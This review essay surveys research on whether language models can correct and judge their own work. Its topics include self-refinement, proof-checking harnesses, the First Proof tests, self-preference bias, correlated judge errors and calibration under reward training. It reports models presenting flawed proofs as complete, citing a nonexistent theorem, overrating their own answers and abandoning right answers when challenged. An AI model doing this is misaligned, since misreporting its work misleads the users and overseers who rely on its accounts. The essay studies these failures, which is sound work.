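In 2023, two methods called Self-Refine and Reflexion popularised having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported gains came from the experiments' design. The experimenters had checked each answer against an answer key and stopped revising once it was right, so revision could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from about 76% to 84% when the key was used this way, but fell to about 75% after two rounds of revision without it.

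In another case, the model appeared to correct itself because the feedback prompt included a requirement that the first prompt had left out.

Gladys Tyen and colleagues tested finding errors separately from fixing them. Even GPT-4, the best model in their test, located the first mistake in a piece of reasoning only about half the time. But models could often correct mistakes when told where they were. A 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Chen and colleagues summarise it as finding that self-correction repeatedly depended on reliable error detection.

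These results concern models from 2023 and 2024 that followed instructions to review a finished answer. They do not show that self-correction is impossible, and developers soon began training models in ways that encouraged it.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement, which means that training rewards responses that lead to right answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned in this way to write longer reasoning and re-examine earlier steps, without being given examples of such behaviour. A model like this can correct some of its errors by abandoning a wrong approach before it gives a first answer.

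In *First Try Matters* (2025), Liwei Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, focusing on cases where a model kept reflecting after reaching an answer. These reflections mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it. The researchers also trained models on examples with different amounts of reflection. Training with more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate and did little to improve the models' ability to correct a wrong one.

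Much of the benefit of long reasoning therefore seems to come from reaching a better first answer. The study doesn't count errors that a model catches before giving that answer, and there may be many.

Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of finished answers. The DeepSeek model that did poorly on P(True) in Phalod's study was trained on a reasoning model's output. But the test didn't let it write out any reasoning first, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

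### Repaired formatting that looks like self-correction

Chen and colleagues found another flaw in how researchers measure self-correction. They asked models to solve problems and then review their own reasoning up to twice, without outside feedback. As is usual in such tests, a program extracted the final answer from each reply and marked the reply wrong if it could not find one, for example because the model had reached its length limit. If the first reply is cut off and the revised one is not, measured accuracy rises even if the model's reasoning was already correct.

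They therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}.$$

The content part covers cases where both answers were readable, so the answer itself must have changed. The recovered part is the share of cases where a right answer replaced an unreadable one, and the lost part is the share where an unreadable answer replaced a right one.

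Revising its answers seemed to raise a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on general academic questions by 14.5 points. Only 0.8 points of this came from replacing one readable answer with another. About a fifth of the model's first replies had contained no readable answer.

The same problem can make revision look harmful. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to lose 5.3 points through revision on these questions, but after the researchers rewrote the prompts and allowed longer replies, it appeared to gain 8.0 points. The content part of the change was close to zero the first time (+0.4) and slightly negative the second time (−2.3).

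An unreadable answer could still have been wrong, in which case the revision corrected a real error. To test this, the researchers kept the reasoning the models had written and forced them to end it with a readable answer. In the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the content part. For the 9-billion-parameter model, a gain of 5.3 points remained. Some of that may be real self-correction, or the forced answer may differ from the one the model would otherwise have given.

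Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1% of their readable answers in 11 of the 13 comparisons outside programming and the science test. In the revision formula, both $r$ and $h$ were close to zero. The exceptions were trivia questions, where revision raised scores by one to five points. This gain is small but surprising, because Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia.

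In five of six tests, the smallest models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers, and their accuracy fell in all five.

The researchers also tested two much larger models. Revision seemed to gain up to 27.5 points, but the part of the gain attributed to content was exactly zero in all five tests. I would not put much weight on this, because four of the five tests had more unreadable answers than the study's own limit allowed. The smaller models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. The study is therefore better evidence about how to measure self-correction than about what the best reasoning models can do.

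### Systems that check their own proofs

A proof is a harder test than a question with a short answer, because a right conclusion doesn't make up for a gap in the argument. Several systems deal with this by generating a proof, checking it and revising it repeatedly. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built one in 2025 for problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students:

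1. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it.
2. The same model, with instructions to act as a strict grader, lists errors and gaps in the solution.
3. The model revises the solution in response.
4. The system accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up if serious problems persist after ten attempts.

With each of three leading models, the system solved five of the six problems. The same models had earned only 21% to 38% of the marks when the best of 32 direct attempts was chosen. The improvement combines the effects of filtering and revision, and the system used much more computation than a single attempt.

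DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, specifically to find and correct errors in its own proofs. The model writes proofs and grades them as correct, correct apart from minor flaws, or wrong. For hard problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 assessments of each. It then revises the best-rated proofs using these assessments, and repeats the process until a proof passes all 64 assessments or it has completed 16 rounds.

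DeepSeek reports that the model solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its proof. But before training the model to assess itself honestly, DeepSeek found that a model asked to write and judge a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

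These results show that a model's own checks can work well on difficult mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of the company's general-purpose models also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. However, olympiad problems have fairly short solutions and draw on a limited body of theory, and models can learn from many past examples with marked solutions.

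### First Proof: the first batch

First Proof is a series of tests on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* (February 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Scientific American reported that when the organisers tried the problems on existing models, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

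OpenAI published an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems. The company at first considered six of the attempts likely to be correct. After the organisers released their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proofs, it concluded that the proof for problem 2 was wrong. It still thought the other five had a high chance of being correct.

This was not purely a test of self-assessment, because OpenAI's staff suggested strategies, sometimes chose the best of several attempts and asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. They also used ChatGPT to help with verification. Both people and models therefore missed the error in problem 2.

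Google DeepMind's proof-writing system Aletheia left four problems without a released solution, according to *RMA* (2026).

Harvard FAS reported that the organisers found some solutions to the first batch nearly impossible to vet, and that it was often unclear how much people had helped. For the next two batches they ran the systems themselves and recruited about 30 expert referees each time.

### What stood after expert review

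*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems in June. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in October and introduced negative scores, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof.

| Test | System | Proofs submitted | Judged correct |
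|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| June | Momus | 10 | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| October | MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| October | Siege | 5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | 10 | 0 |

The June figures count proofs that needed at most minor revisions. Scientific American notes that some were borderline, and First Proof later credited ProofCouncil with one more success. The October figures count proofs as correct if they scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

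In June, 22 of the AI systems' 39 proofs did not pass. According to the referees' summaries, only five of those 22 included an open admission that the proof was incomplete, and none of the 17 successful ones did. Discarding those five would have raised the share of correct proofs from 44% to only 50%.

ProofCouncil, for example, made some progress on problem 4 and clearly stated that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its attempt at problem 5 as a complete proof, but it contained a serious error. ChatGPT did not acknowledge a gap in any of its five failed proofs, perhaps partly because its prompt instructed it not to return until it had a complete proof. Three of the five failed proofs with an acknowledged gap came from Momus, whose runs had technical failures and whose controlling program added some disclaimers itself.

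Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI-generated proofs often treated routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. In problem 5, ChatGPT had to show that a property holds at every point, but it cited a theorem that guarantees the property only at almost every point, which allows exceptions. ChatGPT called this step the key point of the proof, so it had identified the difficulty but not checked the step properly. In problem 4, it cited a theorem that was essentially the claim it had to prove. The paper it named, by the person who wrote the problem, contains no such theorem.

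Some harnesses tried to check their citations, but many false ones still got through. The referees' reports can also be used to test how well models locate errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses them for a benchmark of 16 proofs, 13 of which are flawed, with 24 errors in total. Because some proofs contain more than one error, a verifier can correctly reject a proof and still miss some of its errors.

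ProofCouncil, UCLA Moonshot and ChatGPT all relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June, which allows a rough comparison of whether more checking helped. UCLA Moonshot cost \$4,799 to run and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT, which cost \$117. ProofCouncil cost about \$3,200 and solved two problems that neither of the others did, though a technical failure left it without an answer to another problem.

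ProofCouncil, which used GPT-6 Astra along with several other models, solved two more problems than Astra alone. In October, First Proof put the cost at \$1,888 for ProofCouncil and \$36 for Astra. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), MerLean was also built on Astra, together with another OpenAI model, but it solved three fewer problems than Astra alone. Elaborate procedures can evidently improve on a single attempt, but they can also make the result worse. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of checking, because such systems also make more attempts and may combine different models.

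Siege, an Anthropic harness that uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit proofs for five of the ten problems. It was right on three of the five it attempted (60%), while Astra submitted proofs for all ten and was right on seven (70%). If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no proof 0, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. Under that scoring, abstaining may have improved Siege's score, because the proofs it held back might have been wrong. Other systems solved the problems Siege skipped, but five problems are too few to measure how well it chose.

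Humanize, which used the open model Kimi K3, cost about \$2,000 to run, but all ten proofs it submitted had major errors. Negative scoring rewards a system for withholding bad proofs, but the system has to recognise them first.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published proofs by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

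The three withdrawn manuscripts are a small share of the 722 in the release, but four days is too short for a thorough review. For comparison, in the second batch of First Proof, 30 experts met for two days to judge 39 proofs. OpenAI supplied a computer-checkable version for 42% of the results in its release. According to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, these did not include the three withdrawn manuscripts.

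The release also provides little evidence of how well the model judged its own work. More than 90% of the problems it attempted led to no published result, so someone or something chose which results to publish. If the model itself rejected most of its failed attempts, that would be impressive. But OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how many wrong proofs the model had judged correct.

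## Do models judge their own answers impartially?

Language models tend to rate an answer higher when it appears to be their own, even if the text is identical. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. They placed each of the four options once in the assistant's turn of a chat, as if the model had given that answer, and once in the user's turn. Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters then rated the option by P(True), as a percentage, and on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

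Models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. Every model showed a gap with every method, ranging from 1.5 to 46 points. In the most extreme cases, a model rated a wrong answer close to 0% as the user's and up to 60% as its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

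Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. But the request for a percentage used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so wording may explain part of that gap.

An answer's place in the conversation is one of five possible reasons why a model may rate its own work too highly:

| Possible cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
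| The answer is in the assistant's turn | Move the same text to the user's turn |
| The model affirms whatever it is shown | Ask about several incompatible answers and add up the confidence |
| The model prefers its own style | Compare its ratings of its own and other texts of equal quality |
| The same weights produce the same errors when writing and judging | Use a different model as the judge |
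| The answer was the best-rated of several | Rate the winner again, independently |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a gap that style, shared errors and selection cannot explain, because these factors would affect an identical answer equally in both places.

### Place, label and authorship

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested separately whether ten models rated work higher when they were told they had written it, when it appeared in the assistant's turn, and when they had actually written it. In some tests, the models wrote software fixes and rated whether the fixes were correct. Telling a model that it had written something had very little effect. Placing the work in the assistant's turn raised the ratings more, most strongly when the model had just written it. The effect was much smaller or absent for work by people or other models.

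Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues nevertheless found large gaps for options the models had not chosen. The difference may be that their multiple-choice answers were single letters, which give no sign of who wrote them.

A model can be more likely to keep an answer presented as its own than one attributed to another model. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city and then let it reconsider. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first choice, and in 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". This difference disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model.

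Moving an answer to the user's turn is an easy remedy. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it reduced expected calibration error on MMLU by an average of 0.10 when confidence was measured with P(True), 0.18 when it was given as a percentage and 0.26 when it was given in words. The average reductions were between 0.06 and 0.18 on maths word problems, misconceptions and questions without answer options. However, better calibration does not imply that a model is better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

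Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings separated working code from faulty code. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, where the code appeared in a user's turn without the earlier conversation. The AUROC was lower in the original conversation because the model's ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code. An AUROC of 0.99 is unusually high for judging code, so the test may have been easy, and the benefit of a fresh context may differ on other tests. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

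These results also mean that developers will miss most of the problem if they use a fixed collection of other people's code to test a model that is supposed to check its own work.

### Affirming whatever is shown

Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence levels for them should add up to 100%. In the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When they were presented as the user's, it was still between 135% and 243%. Much of the overconfidence therefore remains after relabelling, because models are too ready to affirm any answer.

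Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found the same tendency in models that judge outputs in general. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 60% of answers are right, and a judge accepts 96% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, only about 66% of the answers it accepts will be right. Such a judge would look quite accurate on a test where nearly all the outputs were valid. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge's verdict on an answer it is shown does not track correctness, which is a particular problem if developers use a model's own verdicts as a training reward.

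One remedy is to ask about alternatives as well. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, calculate P(True) for the answer $a$ and for each alternative $d_1, \dots, d_K$, and use the relative value

$$\frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

as the confidence. Here $P$ stands for P(True), and $\tau$ determines how strongly differences between the answers count. If a model gives its answer a P(True) of 0.9 but also gives three alternatives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, its confidence at $\tau = 0.7$ falls from 90% to 29%.

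For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this reduced expected calibration error from 0.161 to 0.065 over 2,000 questions, but it required several extra checks per question. Part of the improvement may come simply from lower confidence. With four options and $\tau = 0.7$, the value Hedna and colleagues used for this model, the formula cannot give a confidence above 58%, even if the model is certain of one option and rejects the other three.

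### Preferring one's own style

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed that models can recognise text they have written. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), models that were better at this preferred their own text more strongly. Khullar and colleagues cite a simpler explanation, by Wataoka and others, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable. A model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition, so it could prefer that output without recognising it as its own.

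A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference isn't always a bias. To test for bias, one can take questions the model got wrong and compare how often it accepts its own wrong answer with how often it accepts an equally wrong answer from another model. The second rate is needed because a model that can't solve a question may accept wrong answers to it regardless of which model wrote them.

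A fresh context doesn't remove this preference, because the style of the text stays the same. Using another model from the same developer as the judge may not help much either. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that models also favour text from other models in their own family.

### Does a different judge solve the problem?

A different model used as the judge did not write the answer and usually has a different style, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so more often if they had the same developer or architecture, or if both were accurate overall. The strongest available judge may therefore make errors especially similar to those of the model it judges.

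*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten judges make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

To see what a correlation of 0.21 means, suppose two judges are each wrong about 20% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 4% of answers. With the correlation, the figure is

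$$0.2^2 + 0.21 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 7.4\%.$$

A different judge removes much of the problem but not all of it. When one judge is wrong, the other catches the mistake 63% of the time. An independent judge would catch it 80% of the time, and a judge with exactly the same errors would never catch it.

Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as

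$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about three and a half independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than five. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

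Using a different kind of model as the judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The paper could not determine how much of this came from similar training and how much from unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If two unrelated judges both disagree with the answer key, the key itself may be wrong.

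### Why the best-rated answer is overrated

Even an impartial judge tends to overrate the answer it picks as best. Suppose a model writes ten equally good answers and rates them, and each rating is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated answer is then no better than the others and only has the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5 points, so the chance that all ten are below 1.5 is $0.933^{10}$, or about 50%. On average, the model overrates its top choice by 1.54 points.

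*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the general case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the ratings, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality, and $\kappa_K$ the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal values ($\kappa_{10} \approx 1.54$). Apart from errors that affect all the candidates alike, the winner is overrated by

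$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

In the example, $h^2 = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the answers' quality varied as much as the rating error, then $h^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{2}$. The best-rated answer would be 1.09 points better than average, but its rating would be 2.18 points above average. Picking it is then worthwhile, as long as nobody treats its rating as an accurate measure of its quality.

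Averaging many ratings reduces the effect if their errors are independent. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes 64 assessments of each proof, which would then cut a random error of one point to an eighth of a point. But when one model writes all the assessments, many may contain the same error. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, averaging 64 ratings reduces the random error only to about 0.71 points, and the highest-rated of ten equally good proofs is still overrated by about 1.1 points.

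The effect can also make useless changes look like progress. Suppose a system tries 99 changes to itself, none of which makes any difference, and accepts each one that gets the highest test score so far. Because the scores differ only by chance, the $i$-th version tested has a probability of $1/i$ of being the best yet. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates that the system will accept 4.2 of the 99 changes on average, so its record will show steady improvement.

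In an experiment with eight starting models, *Third Eye* (2026) found no overestimate when the system had only one candidate and an overestimate of 2.09 percentage points when it chose among three. Scoring the chosen candidate on questions that were not used to choose it avoids this error. Rating the candidate again also removes the error if the new rating's random error is independent of the first rating's. But if a model still overrates its own answer the second time, selection is not the explanation.

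Chen and colleagues refer to a companion preprint, *Excess self-confirmation* (2026), that aims to separate the two effects in systems that repeatedly evaluate their own work. The method is to subtract the overrating that selection alone would produce. If the winner of ten equally good answers is overrated by 2 points and selection accounts for 1.54, the remaining 0.46 needs another explanation, such as the system's growing tendency to approve of its own answers. When no formula gives the selection effect, a control run with shuffled feedback can measure it directly.

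### Giving way when challenged

Overconfident models can also abandon their answers too easily. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!". The table gives the number of right answers, with right answers lost and wrong answers corrected in brackets.

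| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (2 lost, 7 corrected) | 166 (14 lost, 11 corrected) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (72 lost, 6 corrected) | 114 (30 lost, 11 corrected) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (9 lost, 10 corrected) | 49 (93 lost, 11 corrected) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (6 lost, 12 corrected) | 77 (14 lost, 18 corrected) |

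The researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike, so being challenged was no evidence that an answer was wrong. GPT-5.2 still lost 54% of its right answers after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% after "You are wrong!".

Simple deference to users would explain Claude's results better than GPT-5.2's, because GPT-5.2 gave way more often to the milder challenge. The scoring also doesn't distinguish a switch to a wrong answer from a reply that no longer gives a clear answer. Newer models may react differently.

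Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models for a confidence level from 1 to 100, which they added to the score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini had the best score, 13,795, which they interpret as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini gave 169 right and 31 wrong answers, and it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Gemini was steady when challenged, but its score is no evidence that it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

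The experiment on latitudes helps explain how a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. Gemma sometimes received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Suppose Gemma is 75% sure of answer B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time recommends A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 56\%,$$

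so it should keep its answer. If the adviser also recommends B, its confidence should rise to 87.5%. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that departs from Bayes' rule. Seeing its own earlier answer makes a model more likely to keep it, but an objection can outweigh this even when the objector is less reliable than the model.

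## Can training make self-assessment more reliable?

Training can make a model's confidence much more accurate on questions like those in the training data, and often somewhat more accurate on other questions. But the usual ways of training and testing models reward confident guesses.

### Errors that next-word training leaves behind

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They explain such errors partly with a theorem about models that have had only the first stage of training, next-word prediction. The theorem relates how often a model generates false statements to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones.

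Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. Assume that the training text is free of errors. To use the model as a judge, draw a statement from the training text or, with equal chance, a random one from $E$, and call it valid if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{generating}} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judging}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

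The last term is a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates the statements that the judge calls valid and how often the training text contains them. The proof is short:

1. Half of the test statements are valid and half are false, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judging}}$ is the share of false statements the judge accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects.
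2. The model generates each accepted false statement with a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of false statements accepted is therefore at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
3. The share of valid text rejected is at most $\delta$ plus the probability that the model generates something the judge rejects. That is either a false statement or one of at most $|V|$ valid ones, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$.
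4. Together, steps 2 and 3 count every false statement the model could generate exactly once, which gives the bound.

A birthday question has two valid replies and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong about 10% of birthday statements and $\delta$ is zero, at least 19% of the model's replies about birthdays are false. A related theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this estimate by about two percentage points.

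The bound works in only one direction. A model that states one popular misconception 30% of the time but is otherwise always right would score almost perfectly on the judging test, because the test draws its false statements at random and would rarely include that one.

The theorem also doesn't mean that a model with accurate confidence has to make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or calculate and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never be wrong, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable. The system's $\delta$ would be large because it abstains more often than the training text does, but we can't infer from that whether the confidence it reports is accurate.

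### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring. The tenth may give partial credit for abstaining.

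Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A threshold of 0 is ordinary grading, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

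Stating the threshold in the question matters as much as the penalty. If the threshold isn't stated, a cautious model does best when penalties are high, and a bold one does best when they are low. If it is stated, one model can adjust to each threshold.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. He works on an air-quality project in which people engage less with displays that flag uncertainty, even when the confident readings are inaccurate. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* also reports his concern that estimating uncertainty could take much more computing power. These may be good reasons for a company not to want a model that abstains, but they don't show that the remedy would fail to reduce errors.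 A company could also set a low confidence threshold for casual questions and a high one for medical advice.

The argument is weaker where it moves from tests to models. Developers probably do choose models partly by their scores, but this doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from those choices rather than from other parts of training.

A later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives an example of the problem. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

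The article also tests the remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so ordinary grading counted it as a step backwards. When the questions stated how abstaining and wrong answers would count, the same method improved the score of every model at every threshold. (At a threshold of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

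The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough. Without the extra check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of their answers were right, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it shows which behaviour the new scoring would reward, but not what training with it would achieve.

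### Why reward training can damage calibration

Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A in 70% of cases and B in the rest, and nothing in the question helps to tell which. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Next-word training minimises the average of

$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Training that gives one point for each right answer maximises

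$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model then always answers A, and its probabilities no longer show that A is wrong 30% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why $\delta$ tends to be small after next-word training. If a model generates the statements it favours less often than they appear in the training text, making all of them slightly more likely reduces the training error. If it generates them too often, making them slightly less likely does the same. Training therefore tends to remove the difference if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, which fits this account.

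Xie and colleagues found that several open models' confidence was near zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level. They then trained Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning, further on next-word prediction. Its average expected calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Further training with rewards or preferences on the same data made its confidence less reliable.

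For maths and trivia, the model learned from its own correct solutions. Training on the original solutions to a set of school maths problems reduced its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. A system that looked up documents only when the repaired model was unsure got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on trivia with 58% of the searches. But the training data covered all seven tasks in the test, so the results don't show that the repair would work on new kinds of question.

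### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Reward training doesn't have to damage calibration, because the reward can depend on the confidence the model states. The formula for that reward matters. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best expected score for stating the probability one actually believes.

The Brier score has this property. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected squared error is

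$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p\,(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$. Any exaggeration or understatement therefore makes the expected score worse.

Penalizing a model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) would train it to exaggerate. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$, the expected penalty is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)\,q$. Whenever $p$ is above one half, the model minimizes this penalty by stating 100%.

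An answer a model has already given is either right or wrong, so "true probability" needs explanation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a system with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled question. In practice, the probability is the share of right answers among cases the model cannot tell apart. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating this share accurately and for learning to make finer distinctions.

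### Rewarding right answers and accurate confidence

A model rewarded only by the Brier score has an easy way to cheat. It can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding a point for a right answer. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

When the model reports its true probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability accurately.

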